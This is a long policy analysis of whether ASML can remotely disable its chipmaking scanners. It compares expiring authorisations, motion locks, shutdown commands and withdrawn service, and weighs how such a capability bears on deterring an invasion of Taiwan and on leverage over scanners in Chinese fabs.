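Suppose a builder buys an excavator on credit and the excavator needs a new code every month. The manufacturer issues the code when the instalment arrives. If the builder stops paying, or drives the excavator somewhere without a phone signal, the manufacturer doesn't have to send anything, and the excavator stops when the last code runs out. (If the manufacturer instead waits for a missed payment and then sends a signal to lock the excavator, it is using a command, and the builder can avoid the lock by staying out of reach.)

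A similar time limit exists in a small way in machine tools, the computer-controlled machines that cut metal parts. The American manufacturer Haas fits some of its machines with a motion sensor and can issue a code that disables the sensor for five days. The code gives permission to move the machine, not to run it.

If a permission lasts for a term *T* and contact ends at a random moment during that term, the machine will run for another *T*/2 on average, and never more than *T*, before it stops. With monthly renewal, that is about 15 days on average and 30 at most. If 100 machines have renewal dates spread evenly over the month, about three will stop each day after the connection fails.

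A permission that expired after 30 days, and that only the maker could renew, would deny an occupier most of the value of the machines. The occupier could still do some work before it expired, such as printing wafers already in progress. But an advanced chip can take six months to make from a bare wafer, so very few new ones would be finished in that time.

A machine could also be set to stop when it loses contact with its maker, an arrangement sometimes called a dead man's switch. This works like a permission to run that expires very soon unless the maker renews it. The short term makes accidental shutdowns more likely, because a cut cable, a storm or a failure at the maker's own offices would stop the machine just as an invasion would.

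### Locks that an event sets off

Several makers of machine tools sell machines that lock when someone moves them. The lock is meant for export control. A precise milling machine can make parts for weapons as well as for cars, and a maker that has checked its buyer can't control who buys the machine second-hand. American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* describes the Japanese company Mazak's version, which won't run after a move until Mazak supplies a unique pass code.

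DMG MORI's *Export Control* says the company equips all its machines with devices that detect relocation, partly in case a customer goes bankrupt and someone else takes the machine. Before a machine can start in a new place, staff responsible for export control register the location and the name of the employee who will visit. That employee takes a GPS reading there, and the two positions have to match. Haas relies on the customer to document the machine's location with photographs of the building and the machine. Haas reviews the submission, typically within one business day, and its export compliance team follows up if anything looks wrong.

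These arrangements are the closest existing parallel to a lock on chipmaking machines, since they are commercial, openly documented and meant to keep equipment from unauthorized users. They would be useful if an invader tried to ship scanners from Taiwan to the mainland, but not if an occupier ran the scanners in place, because the lock is triggered by moving the machine.

Motion locks also have a particular problem in Taiwan, which has frequent earthquakes. TechCentral reported that a major one led TSMC to evacuate production lines in 2024. If a sensor can't distinguish an earthquake from the removal of a machine, it could lock every scanner in a fab at once. A maker would have to combine motion data with other evidence, such as a change of location.

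Honest owners can also be locked out. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* relays a complaint from someone who bought a Mori Seiki milling machine outright, then found that moving it at all would shut it down until the manufacturer provided an unlock code. Such an owner has to hope that the manufacturer still exists, still supports the model and doesn't charge too much for the code.

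### The trains that stopped in Poland

Mazak and DMG MORI announced their locks, but in Poland there is a dispute over whether the train manufacturer Newag built one without telling its customers. Railway Technology reports that in 2022 the rail operator in Lower Silesia found that four of its Newag Impuls trains would not start, and sent them to an independent workshop, SPS. According to other accounts, including 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked*, the trains failed after the workshop had worked on them.

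With so many trains out of service, the operator had to change its timetable, and SPS faced contractual penalties for every day of delay. According to RAILTARGET, Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS then hired Dragon Sector, a group of hackers, who got trains running again. RollingStock World's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* reports that the group says it found undocumented code that blocks a train when it stands in an independent repair shop or after it has travelled a million kilometres.

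The trains stopped, and outsiders restarted them. Newag denies that it blocked the trains on purpose, according to Railway Supply's *Hacker scandal involving Newag trains*. It sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, seeking €1.37 million, and Poland's antitrust authority and prosecutors took up the case.

If Dragon Sector is right, a maker can hide a lock in a large and expensive machine, and the owner may not discover it until it activates. TSMC's apparent acceptance of ASML's machines is therefore weak evidence that they contain no lock. But the Polish case also shows why a maker shouldn't count on such a lock forever. A small team with access to the trains and a strong reason to fix them did so without the manufacturer's help. An occupier of a Taiwanese fab would have much greater resources and an even stronger reason, though a scanner is also far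 more complicated than a train and much less tolerant of mistakes.

### Withholding service

Denying service stops a machine more slowly than a lock does, but a fab can't get around it with software skills alone. If a mirror degrades, for example, the fab needs a replacement.

The pandemic showed, in a mild form, what happens when ASML's specialists can't reach the machines. When a ban stopped travel from Europe to the United States in 2020, the company feared losses of millions or even billions, according to ASML's *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic*. Within days, more than 100 of its experts were working from home on a way to help engineers inside customers' cleanrooms through headsets and cameras. The account is ASML's own and flatters the company, but ASML would not have needed to rush if local engineers could have managed alone for long.

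Until then, chipmakers had been reluctant to allow even a camera into a fab, for fear of losing secrets. ASML told Electronics360 that GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, was the first to agree. Outside experts had taken at least 24 hours to respond to unforeseen problems, but now people in three or four countries could look at the same fault together.

Better remote support has made fabs more efficient, but it has also given toolmakers another service they could withhold. If ASML cut off this support to a fab, the machines would keep running at first. The fab would notice the loss when a fault occurred that its local engineers could not fix, and again when it ran out of a part. How soon this happened would depend on luck, the stock of spares and whether ASML's local engineers had stayed.

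Service denial is also the only method that other companies can undo without breaking a lock. The Polish operator could send its trains to SPS because independent workshops exist for trains, but none exist for EUV machines. Owners of older scanners are more likely to find another company to service them, so a refusal by ASML would probably do less harm.

### Three hard cases

If an occupier disconnects a scanner before ASML's command arrives, the command fails. The claim that ASML "can" disable its machines may therefore be true in peacetime and false on the second day of a war. The claim is more robust for a machine that needs an authorisation that expires, because the maker set up the expiry years earlier and the disconnected machine will stop without anyone acting on the day.

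A captured fab is harder to stop if its staff cooperate with the occupier. The engineers know the machines and may be able to restart a scanner if ASML's command merely switches it off. They could also conceal the occupation by approving remote sessions and asking for renewals as usual. ASML would presumably hear about an invasion of Taiwan on the news, so the deception wouldn't work in that case. It might work for a single fab in a more confused situation, such as a gradual political takeover that left the same managers in place.

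DMG MORI handles this kind of problem by sending its own employee to inspect the machine. That works in peacetime, but in an occupied city the employee could be under the same pressure as everyone else. Requiring someone outside the country to agree to the release would be safer, but it would slow every legitimate restart.

In the last case, the maker loses contact with machines that are still in friendly hands. Suppose China cuts Taiwan's undersea cables but doesn't land, and TSMC keeps its fabs running. ASML couldn't send a command to disable the scanners, but it wouldn't want to. If the scanners needed monthly authorisations, however, they would all stop within 30 days unless ASML found another way to deliver the renewals. China would have shut down Taiwan's chip industry without firing at a fab, through a mechanism meant to protect that industry. Longer authorisations would reduce this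 danger, but they would also give an occupier more time before the machines stopped.

If the maker loses contact with a machine, it also cannot confirm that a stop has worked. ASML receives no data from a scanner that has shut down or from one that is still running with its data connection cut.

### What mistaken stops would cost

Any mechanism that can stop a machine will sometimes stop one by mistake. For expiring authorisations, the expected number of wrongful stops in a year is

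$$F = N \times r \times p$$

where *N* is the number of machines, *r* is how many times a year each one renews, and *p* is the chance that a renewal fails wrongly. If 100 machines renew monthly and each renewal fails wrongly once in 1,000 times, then *F* = 100 × 12 × 0.001 = 1.2 stops a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 70%.

Renewing more often shortens the time an occupier could use the machines but raises the number of mistakes in proportion. With the same 100 machines and the same failure rate:

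| Renewal | Longest run after the last renewal | Wrongful stops a year |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1 day | 36.5 |
| Weekly | 7 days | 5.2 |
| Monthly | About 30 days | 1.2 |
| Yearly | 365 days | 0.1 |

The failure rate here is an assumption, because toolmakers have not published one. The cost of each stop depends mostly on how long it lasts. At €2,000 a minute, which is in line with ASML's estimate for an idle scanner, an hour costs €120,000 and a full day €2.9 million. So 1.2 stops a year would cost about €144,000 if the maker fixed each one within an hour, and about €3.5 million if each fix took a day, as Haas's reviews typically do. Both sums are small compared with the roughly €24 billion that 100 standard EUV scanners cost.

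Starting the renewal early would reduce the number further. If a machine began trying to renew a week before its permission ran out, a brief network fault would no longer stop it. That wouldn't help if the maker had wrongly cancelled the customer's account, because every attempt would fail.

The bigger danger is a mistake that stops all the machines at once. Suppose the 1-in-1,000 failure happens at the maker's end and blocks a whole month's renewals for all 100 machines. The average is still 1.2 wrongful stops a year, but all 100 machines would stop together about once every 83 years. One day of that would cost €288 million at the same rate, and probably more, because the fab would have no other scanners to take over the work. TSMC's infected tool in 2018 suggests that such failures are a realistic worry.

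An attacker might also cause a stop on purpose. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* lists the risk that malware could pass through its products into customers' systems. A working off-switch would make the maker a more attractive target, since a thief who gained control of it could threaten much of the world's production of advanced chips. Chipmakers would have good reason to resist any design that created this risk and to ask what ASML's existing access already allows.

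### Which means fits Bloomberg's description

Bloomberg's sources said that ASML could "remotely force a shutoff" as part of servicing and updating EUV machines. Their description best fits a command, sent either directly or inside an update. The word "force" suggests that someone at ASML would act at the time of the shutoff, and Gerhardt's slides confirm that ASML has a channel for sending commands to its machines.

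The story's wording could also describe an expiring authorisation, though that is a less natural reading. A machine that needs regular updates to keep running is similar to one that needs regular permission. The sources' separate remark about spare parts describes service denial. Nothing in the story suggests a lock triggered by moving the machine.

If ASML has built in an expiring authorisation that only it can renew, an invader who seized a working fab could keep producing chips for a few weeks or months at most, even after disconnecting the machines. If ASML can only send a shutdown command, it might have to disable TSMC's machines before anyone knew whether the invasion would succeed.

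## Whether the threat of a shutdown deters an invasion of Taiwan

If ASML shut down TSMC's machines during an invasion, Beijing would get fewer chips, but the war would already have started. A shutdown would do far more good if Chinese leaders expected it and therefore decided not to invade. For that to happen, five things have to be true:

1. Beijing would value Taiwan's fabs if it captured them.
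2. The fabs are valuable to Beijing only if they run.
3. A shutdown would work in wartime.
4. Beijing believes that someone would order it.
5. That belief changes Beijing's decision.

Only the Chinese leadership knows how it weighs these matters, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### The silicon shield

The idea that electronics protect Taiwan is older than EUV. Craig Addison, an Australian journalist, coined the term "silicon shield" around 2000. In the United States Institute of Peace podcast *'Silicon Shield'*, the researcher Jeremy Chiang explains that Addison meant Taiwan's huge share of computer manufacturing, not TSMC. An invasion would have disrupted the world economy, which gave the United States a reason to prevent one. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) compares the shield to Kuwait's oil, a resource so important that America would intervene to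 protect it.

China later came to depend on Taiwan too. It bought 36% of its imported chips there, according to *Taiwan cautions Beijing over semiconductor exports* (Suzuki and Yamashita, 2022). But *Closing the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (McKinney and Hinck, 2025) argues that the shield restrained Beijing from 2000 to 2022, and that many such restraints have since weakened.

The silicon shield protects Taiwan because its fabs are running and other countries need them. A kill switch would instead make the fabs useless to a conqueror. People often treat the two as one argument, but they can work against each other.

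### Whether Beijing wants the fabs

Some prominent people in China talk about taking TSMC. McKinney cites the economist Chen Wenling, who called for seizing it in June 2022, and the columnist Chen Feng, who described Taiwan's chip industry as a potential "springboard" for China's economy. But McKinney omits a condition in Chen Wenling's statement. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, quotes Chen Wenling as saying that China must seize TSMC if the West imposes sanctions like those on Russia. Under that condition, the fabs would compensate China for a break with the West rather than give it a reason to cause one.

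Cliff (2022), in *Broken Nest*, a US Army War College podcast, doubts that material gains matter much to Beijing. China already trades with Taiwan and invests there almost without restriction, so the value of formal unification would be almost entirely symbolic, and no outsider can calculate how much Beijing would sacrifice for it. China also wanted Taiwan long before anyone made advanced chips there.

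McKinney replies that this explains why Beijing wants Taiwan, but not why it hasn't invaded. For 75 years the expected losses from an invasion have outweighed the expected gains, and capturing working fabs would add to the gains. This is a fair answer, but it makes the fabs only one of many factors in Beijing's decision. Defense Priorities adds that China is still trying to build its own chip industry and hiring away Taiwanese engineers, which suggests that it isn't counting on getting the technology by conquest.

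### What a stopped fab is worth

Beijing could still benefit if Taiwan's fabs stopped making chips, because its rivals would lose those chips too. Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The Global Microchip Conflict*. American companies rely on them heavily, while export controls already keep many of them from Chinese buyers. McKinney points out that the more chips the controls keep from China in peacetime, the less it would suffer from losing Taiwan's chips in a war.

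Beijing could also use captured fabs as leverage. If ASML can switch the machines back on, Beijing could offer to resume chip exports in return for an end to sanctions, and countries that badly need chips might be tempted to accept.

But to accept such an offer, the Netherlands would have to let ASML service EUV machines under Chinese control, and it has never let ASML ship one to China. Beijing would also earn nothing from the idle machines while it waited for an agreement. Stopped fabs are therefore probably worth much less to Beijing than running ones. They are still worth something, though, and a shutdown that ASML can reverse preserves more of that value than one it can't.

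### What a switch adds when the machines would stop anyway

Even if a shutdown command got through before an invader cut the connection, it would stop machines that were going to fail anyway without ASML's parts and engineers. The war might stop them even sooner. Defense Priorities quotes a 2021 warning from a US congressional commission that uncontrolled shutdowns of Taiwan's fabs would damage equipment that could take months or years to repair or replace.

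An example with invented numbers shows what a remote shutdown adds to the loss of ASML's support. Suppose an invader captures 60 working EUV machines. Without ASML's support, they fail at a steady rate until none is running after four weeks. An average of 30 machines run over that period, so the invader gets 120 machine-weeks of output (a machine-week is one machine running for one week). An immediate shutdown would deny the invader all 120.

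More generally, if *N* machines fail steadily over *T* weeks, a shutdown after *d* weeks denies the occupier

$$D = \frac{N\,(T-d)^2}{2T}$$

machine-weeks of output. For 60 machines:

| Time until all the machines fail unaided | Denied by an immediate shutdown | Denied by a shutdown after one week | Denied by a shutdown after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 120 | 68 | 30 |
| 12 weeks | 360 | 303 | 250 |
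| 26 weeks | 780 | 721 | 665 |
| 52 weeks | 1,560 | 1,501 | 1,442 |

The faster the machines fail on their own, the less the switch adds and the more important it is to use it immediately. If the machines decline over four weeks, waiting one week loses 44% of the switch's effect. The switch isn't very important if the machines stop as quickly without ASML's parts as Bloomberg's sources said, also because an occupier would finish few chips in four weeks.

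The switch would be much more useful against an occupier with a year's stock of spare parts and engineers willing to help, because an immediate shutdown would then deny the occupier 13 times as much output as in the four-week case.

McKinney thinks a cutoff of parts doesn't threaten Beijing with a permanent loss, because Chinese engineers would eventually find a good enough way to run the captured machines, as they have with older DUV technology. A kill switch has the same weakness. It only takes away the first weeks or months of output, and engineers who could replace ASML's parts and expertise after a few years could probably get around a software lock as well. A command that wrecked the machines would avoid this problem, but nobody has reported that ASML can send one.

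### The "broken nest" proposal

The original idea, proposed in *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), was for Taiwan to threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

McKinney and Harris thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. They therefore wanted to rely less on deterrence by denial (convincing an attacker that the attack will fail) and more on deterrence by punishment (convincing the attacker that the harm will outweigh the gains even if the attack succeeds). At the time, China made only 6% of the chips it used. Losing TSMC would have halted its high-tech industries in the middle of a war, without the United States having to threaten a great-power war.

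The threat is hard to make credible because once an invasion has begun, deterrence has failed, and Taiwan would gain little by destroying its most valuable industry. To address this, McKinney and Harris suggested public commitments by Taiwan's leaders, plans to evacuate the engineers, and an automatic mechanism that would go off once someone had confirmed an invasion. They cited as a precedent Sweden's threat to wreck its own iron ore mines to deter Nazi Germany. They also proposed sanctions, plans to fire missiles at SMIC's fab in Shanghai, and assurances to Beijing that Washington did not support Taiwanese independence. They wrote that none of the punishments would be enough alone.

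*Broken Nest* was the US Army War College's most downloaded paper of 2021, according to Data Center Dynamics, but Taiwanese officials rejected the idea of destroying the fabs. Taiwan News reported that Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators in October 2022 that this was unnecessary because China could not make chips there without ASML's machines, even if the buildings were intact. According to Gizmodo, Chen compared TSMC to a golden hen that would lay no golden eggs for China.

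The argument resurfaced in May 2023, when the American congressman Seth Moulton raised the idea at a conference of warning China that the United States would "blow up TSMC". Moulton said he was not advocating this, and Taiwan's premier complained that a video clip spreading on Chinese social media had taken the remark out of context, according to FTV News (2023). Even so, the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate the destruction of any Taiwanese facility, Taiwan News reported. Hioe (2023), writing from Taiwan, called an American attack on TSMC an act of war and objected that such talk ignored how the Taiwanese might respond.

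McKinney blames Chinese disinformation for presenting a proposal about Taiwan's own choices as an American plot to bomb the island. This is partly true, but several Americans had already made statements that supported the story. Sims reports in *Former Trump official claims the US would destroy TSMC plants* that Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, said the United States and its allies would destroy TSMC's plants if they couldn't stop an invasion. Elbridge Colby, later Donald Trump's nominee for the Pentagon's top policy job, wrote in 2023 that it would be "insane" to let China take TSMC untouched.

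Other Americans opposed the idea. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, told Moulton's audience that destroying TSMC would do $2 trillion of damage to the world economy within a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argued that the United States could keep the company out of Chinese hands without physically destroying it. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* pointed out that Taiwan's military needs advanced chips for its missiles, and recommended a chip embargo on China instead.

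### Whether Beijing would believe the threat

Defense Priorities argues that a deterrent's effectiveness depends on how severe the threat is and how likely someone is to carry it out. A remote shutdown is a less severe threat than blowing up fabs, but a more believable one. At the €2,000 a minute used earlier for an idle scanner, stopping 60 of them for a day would cost about €173 million. Replacing 60 standard EUV machines would cost about €14 billion and take more than a year of ASML's EUV sales. A government might therefore order a shutdown based on information too uncertain to justify demolition.

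McKinney thinks the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more credible. That is plausible, since the Dutch would not be wrecking their own main industry. McKinney also writes that Taiwan's authorities and ASML appear to be "actively messaging" the threat, and that the Dutch government has practised using the switch, but Bloomberg's sources mentioned only a simulated invasion. No government has publicly threatened a shutdown or said who would order one, so Beijing knows of the threat mostly from anonymous sources in the press, unless someone has told it privately.

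Beijing might also expect the other side to hesitate. An unnamed Chinese analyst with naval connections told McKinney and Harris that China's military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours. This is only one person's account, and the goal is very ambitious, but even a much slower invasion would give officials in The Hague little time to consult ASML, Taipei and Washington before they lost their connection to the fabs.

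A cutoff of parts is a far more credible threat than a remote shutdown. To let ASML supply an occupied fab, the Dutch government would have to reverse its policy of keeping EUV machines out of Chinese hands. Chinese leaders can be nearly certain that the fab would lose ASML's support, but they have to guess whether its machines would be disabled remotely.

### Whether it would change the decision

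Cliff says McKinney and Harris treat China as a single rational actor that compares the expected results of invasion and restraint. In those terms, Beijing invades if

$$p\,(S + qV) - C > R$$

Here *p* is the chance that the invasion succeeds, *S* is the value of unification, *V* is the value of fully working fabs, and *q* is the share of that value Beijing expects to obtain. *C* is the expected cost of the war, and *R* is the value of leaving things as they are. If the threat of a shutdown lowers *q* by Δ*q*, it lowers the expected payoff from invading by *p*Δ*qV*. The threat prevents a war only if invasion would otherwise have looked better than restraint by less than that amount.

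That amount is probably small. The expected loss of ASML's parts and engineers has already pushed *q* towards zero, so the switch can't lower it much further. The other terms are very large. Defense Priorities cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that a year of severe war with the United States would shrink China's economy by 25 to 35%. Cliff notes that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5% of its economy, and that a war would probably end that trade. He also summarises, and agrees with, Eric Chan of the US Air Force, who argued in a reply to *Broken Nest* that losing the chip industry would be minor next to the rest of the damage.

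McKinney accepts that any improvement in deterrence is "on the margin". Despite these doubts, Cliff says that anything that makes an attack worse for China can only help to deter it. A small effect could matter if Chinese leaders were nearly undecided about invading, or were choosing whether to invade this year or later. Defense Priorities suggests that if Beijing does care about losing Taiwan's chips, it will probably wait until it can make its own. In that case, the threat of losing them would have delayed a war.

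Cliff's more basic objection is that governments don't behave like single rational people. Chinese leaders want to stay in power, and they might lose it if China seemed about to lose Taiwan permanently. Cliff thinks they would then accept almost any harm. So a threat to the fabs is most likely to deter Beijing when it sees an invasion as an opportunity it could pass up, and least likely when it believes it is about to lose Taiwan for good.

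### Evidence from other crises

The political scientists Pham and Scholten (2026) have tested the broader idea that dependence on foreign suppliers prevents wars. In *The Chain of Peace*, they argue that what countries trade matters more than how much they trade. An invader can seize oil or farmland and use it, but a captured chip factory needs supplies from countries the invader doesn't control. If TSMC could make advanced chips entirely from Taiwanese inputs, they write, its fabs would be a reason to invade.

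The network of suppliers behind TSMC has been called a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. The network includes ASML and the German firms that supply its optics and light sources, as well as American makers of chip-design software and Japanese chemical companies.

Pham and Scholten's essay draws on their academic study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). The study covers all international crises and whether each escalated, and uses qualitative comparative analysis to find combinations of conditions that regularly accompany the outcome. They conclude that complex supply chains reduce conflict on the whole, and that a country can unintentionally make war more likely by bringing production home. They illustrate the mechanism with a case study of chips in relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

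This is useful evidence that dependence on suppliers can restrain governments, but it doesn't measure how much safer Taiwan is. A study of crises also leaves out disputes that never became crises, where deterrence may have worked best. No past crisis closely resembles an attack on Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

Pham and Scholten may be right that supply chains deter conflict more than the amount of trade does, but the amount seems to matter too. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* reports a finding by Ling Feng and colleagues that doubling trade between two countries lowers their probability of armed conflict by roughly 30%, for example from 10% to about 7%.

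Pham and Scholten mention the kill switch only briefly, and their argument doesn't depend on it. If foreign suppliers can already make the fabs useless by withdrawing support, a remote command adds little. They worry more that export controls are pushing China to do without those suppliers. They cite assessments that China won't have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030, and recommend narrower controls with expiry dates. They admit that this advice assumes the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who expects a war soon might prefer to keep China as far behind as possible now.

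McKinney is also concerned about export controls, and adds that if China tries to replace Western technology and fails, it may start to see capturing Taiwan's fabs as its only way to catch up.

### How the threat could backfire

Working fabs give Beijing a reason to limit the damage of an attack. Trump told Bloomberg in 2024 that China would hesitate to bombard Taiwan because it didn't want to lose the chip plants. If Beijing expects the machines to be disabled anyway, it has less reason to spare them or the power stations that supply them. It might still spare them in the hope of restarting the machines later, but that hope would also make the threat of a shutdown a weaker deterrent.

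The threat could also reduce America's interest in defending Taiwan. Moulton has argued that war becomes more likely if China concludes that the United States no longer needs Taiwanese chips. A kill switch would ease the American fear that China could capture the fabs and leap ahead, but not the fear of losing the chips. It would therefore probably weaken American resolve less than moving production to the United States would. Trump administration officials have demanded that 40% of chip manufacturing move there by 2028, according to the Stimson Center.

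A shutdown would cut off chips to the rest of the world as well as China. Defense Priorities quotes an industry study which estimated that a year without Taiwan's foundries, the fabs that make chips for other companies, would cost electronics makers $490 billion in revenue. Replacing the foundries permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion. McKinney answers that an invasion would cause enormous damage whatever happened to the fabs. That is true if the invasion succeeds or the fighting lasts, but if Taiwan drove the invaders off within days, the shutdown itself could cause much of the disruption.

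Officials might also shut the machines down by mistake. Preparations for a large Chinese military exercise can resemble preparations for an invasion, and officials who fear losing their connection to the machines have a reason to act early. McKinney says a remote shutdown allows "the avoidance of accidental triggering". It is safer than explosives, but because a mistake would do less damage, officials might act on a weaker warning. Beijing could then take the shutdown as a sign that its opponents expected war, and speed up its own plans. It could also stage alarming exercises on purpose and let TSMC bear the cost of each false alarm.

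The threat of a shutdown would have almost no purpose in a blockade, because Chinese forces would not hold the fabs and shutting the machines down would only increase the pressure on Taiwan. Pham and Scholten think supply chains could help deter a blockade too, if governments make clear in advance which Chinese actions they would punish and how China could end the punishment. But governments would then have to threaten the machines and supplies that China itself uses.

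## What leverage it gives over machines installed in China

Bloomberg's 2024 story was about EUV machines, which are barred from export to China. The best scanners in Chinese fabs are immersion DUV machines, and nobody has publicly reported that ASML can disable those remotely, though it may well be able to. The idea that a kill switch gives Western governments power over China's own chip industry is therefore an inference from EUV machines to DUV machines. ASML can certainly stop servicing the DUV machines, and the US Congress has spent much of 2026 arguing over whether to make it do so.

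### The scanners in Chinese fabs

The best current count of immersion scanners in China is 343. Faisal (2026), in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, credits the figure to the consultancy CTS and describes them all as ASML machines, which is probably wrong. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, gives the same total for advanced chipmaking, but the article Chiu cites for it refers to 270 ASML scanners that can make 7-nanometre processors. The other 73 could be Nikon's, or ASML models less suited to that work. @lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous engineer behind the LithoWar website, estimates that the fleet has about 350 machines worth over $25 billion. At ASML's average price in 2025, 343 new machines would cost a similar amount, about €27 billion, though many of those in China are years old.

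Chinese chipmakers use immersion scanners for much more than AI processors. SMIC prints 7-nanometre logic chips with them, including processors for Huawei. CXMT uses them to make DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and YMTC uses them to make flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. If a fab's immersion scanners stopped, the fab could not print its finest layers, even if every other machine still worked.

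### Whether ASML could stop them

The threat of a shutdown would give leverage only if ASML could stop these scanners over a connection that Chinese fabs had left open, Beijing believed that someone might order a shutdown, and China could not restart the machines. Beijing's concessions would also have to outweigh the harm the threat did to the people making it.

The technical assumption is reasonable. The command link in Gerhardt's slides apparently covers DUV scanners too, and nothing published suggests they would be harder to stop than EUV ones. But some of China's scanners may be too old or isolated to have a link.

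The bigger problem is that ASML's command needs a connection to the machines, which a Chinese fab can cut. A Taiwanese owner might want the command to arrive, but a Chinese owner would be its target and wouldn't have to wait for an emergency to disconnect. Managers of Chinese fabs have had a reason to consider doing so since May 2024. They could also open the connection only when an engineer needs it. The loss of ASML's remote diagnosis discourages them, especially if their fab is pushing its scanners to print finer patterns than the machines are suited to.

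Nobody has published how many scanners in China are connected. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 60% of the 343 are online at a given moment and that a command works on 80% of those. About 165 would stop and 178 would keep running. Owners would presumably disconnect the remaining scanners the same day.

An expiring authorisation would get around this, but there is no evidence that ASML's DUV scanners have one. If they did, any Chinese fab that had left a scanner offline for longer than the authorisation lasts would have discovered this.

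### Threatening a shutdown, ordering one and withdrawing service

A public threat to shut down the scanners would prompt Chinese fabs to disconnect them. Beijing would give in to the threat only if

$$p\,u\,L > K$$

where *p* is the chance Beijing sees of the threat being real, *u* is the share of scanners that ASML can still reach, *L* is the loss if all of them stop, and *K* is the cost of conceding. At the €2,000 a minute used earlier for an idle scanner, stopping 343 of them for 30 days would cost about €30 billion. That rate suits a leading fab and is probably too high for many in China. If Beijing saw a 10% chance of a shutdown, its expected loss would be €3 billion. If the fabs then disconnected nine scanners in ten, the expected loss would fall to €300 million, plus whatever they lost by giving up remote support. Few demands worth making of Beijing would cost it so little to grant.

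A shutdown without warning would disable more machines than one threatened in advance, but it would leave less to bargain with. ASML could offer to switch the scanners back on in return for a concession. Beijing would then have to weigh the offer against the chance of a second shutdown, and Chinese fabs would disconnect the scanners as soon as they restarted. So the capability can be used against China only once, and it is most effective if nobody has threatened to use it.

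A shutdown in China would also affect ASML's customers elsewhere. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel can't be sure at present whether ASML can stop machines they own, or whether it would do so for a government, and a shutdown would settle both questions. They could then demand control over every command that enters their fabs, and some might consider Nikon more seriously for their DUV scanners. Chinese engineers would also have hundreds of stopped machines to study, and what they learned could help an occupier of Taiwan get around a shutdown there. Using the capability in a trade dispute might therefore destroy whatever value it has in deterring an invasion of Taiwan.

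Withdrawing service takes effect more slowly than remote disabling, but a fab can't protect itself by disconnecting its machines from the network. A government can also withdraw service from some fabs and not others, or restore it later. However, because withdrawal is slow, fabs would have time to hire engineers and stockpile spare parts, and threatening it first would give them more time.

### Two fabs that lost their toolmakers

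The United States has twice caused American toolmakers to leave a Chinese memory-chip maker, with very different results.

The first was Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed start-up preparing to make DRAM in south-eastern China. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which meant that companies needed a licence to supply it with American goods or technology. Days later American prosecutors charged it with conspiring to steal trade secrets from the memory maker Micron. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers almost at once, and UMC, the Taiwanese company developing Jinhua's manufacturing process, suspended its work. Jinhua's plans for mass production collapsed within months. It settled with Micron in 2023, and an American judge acquitted it in February 2024, more than five years after it was listed.

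YMTC was already producing flash memory in volume when the United States issued much broader rules on 7 October 2022. These barred American companies and citizens from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. Within days, KLA and Lam Research paused support for machines they had installed at YMTC and pulled out staff. The Commerce Department added YMTC to the Entity List that December. The company cut jobs and had to delay its expansion, but it kept making chips, raised money from state investors and bought more Chinese equipment. In 2023, analysts took apart a consumer storage drive and found a YMTC chip with 232 layers of memory cells, among the most advanced flash memory on sale.

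The contrast suggests that withdrawal does most damage to a fab that isn't working yet. Jinhua had no proven process and lacked the experienced staff to finish one, and it lost its technology partner as well as its toolmakers. YMTC had a proven process and experienced staff, and it could run its machines while it looked for replacements. Most of China's 343 scanners are in fabs more like YMTC's than Jinhua's.

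YMTC kept some foreign support, however. American toolmakers can't service advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis based partly on conversations with people in government and the industry. YMTC therefore lost support for its etching, deposition and inspection machines, where Chinese suppliers are strongest or where it could turn to Japan, but kept it for lithography, where China is weakest. Its survival is good evidence that a running fab can outlast the loss of several toolmakers, but much weaker evidence that it could outlast the loss of ASML. There are no reports that a toolmaker remotely stopped a machine at either company.

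### How long the scanners would run without ASML

Estimates of a servicing ban's effect vary widely. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports a ban, says it could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect every affected tool to be inoperable within a year, but ChinaTalk itself doesn't expect Chinese fabs to come to a sudden stop.

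If the 343 scanners failed at a steady rate over one year after a servicing ban, Chinese fabs would still get about 172 scanner-years of work out of them, or about 515 if the failures were spread over three years. A successful remote shutdown on the first day would deny China that output, which is the strongest reason for a government to want one in addition to a servicing ban.

ChinaTalk gives two reasons to expect the longer period. One is that if ASML left, the fabs could offer its local engineers higher salaries to carry on. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time engineers at Chinese fabs. They hire most of them in China, and some work for Chinese subcontractors. The fabs would find it harder to replace the specialists whom ASML flies in, or the colleagues abroad whom local engineers ask for help.

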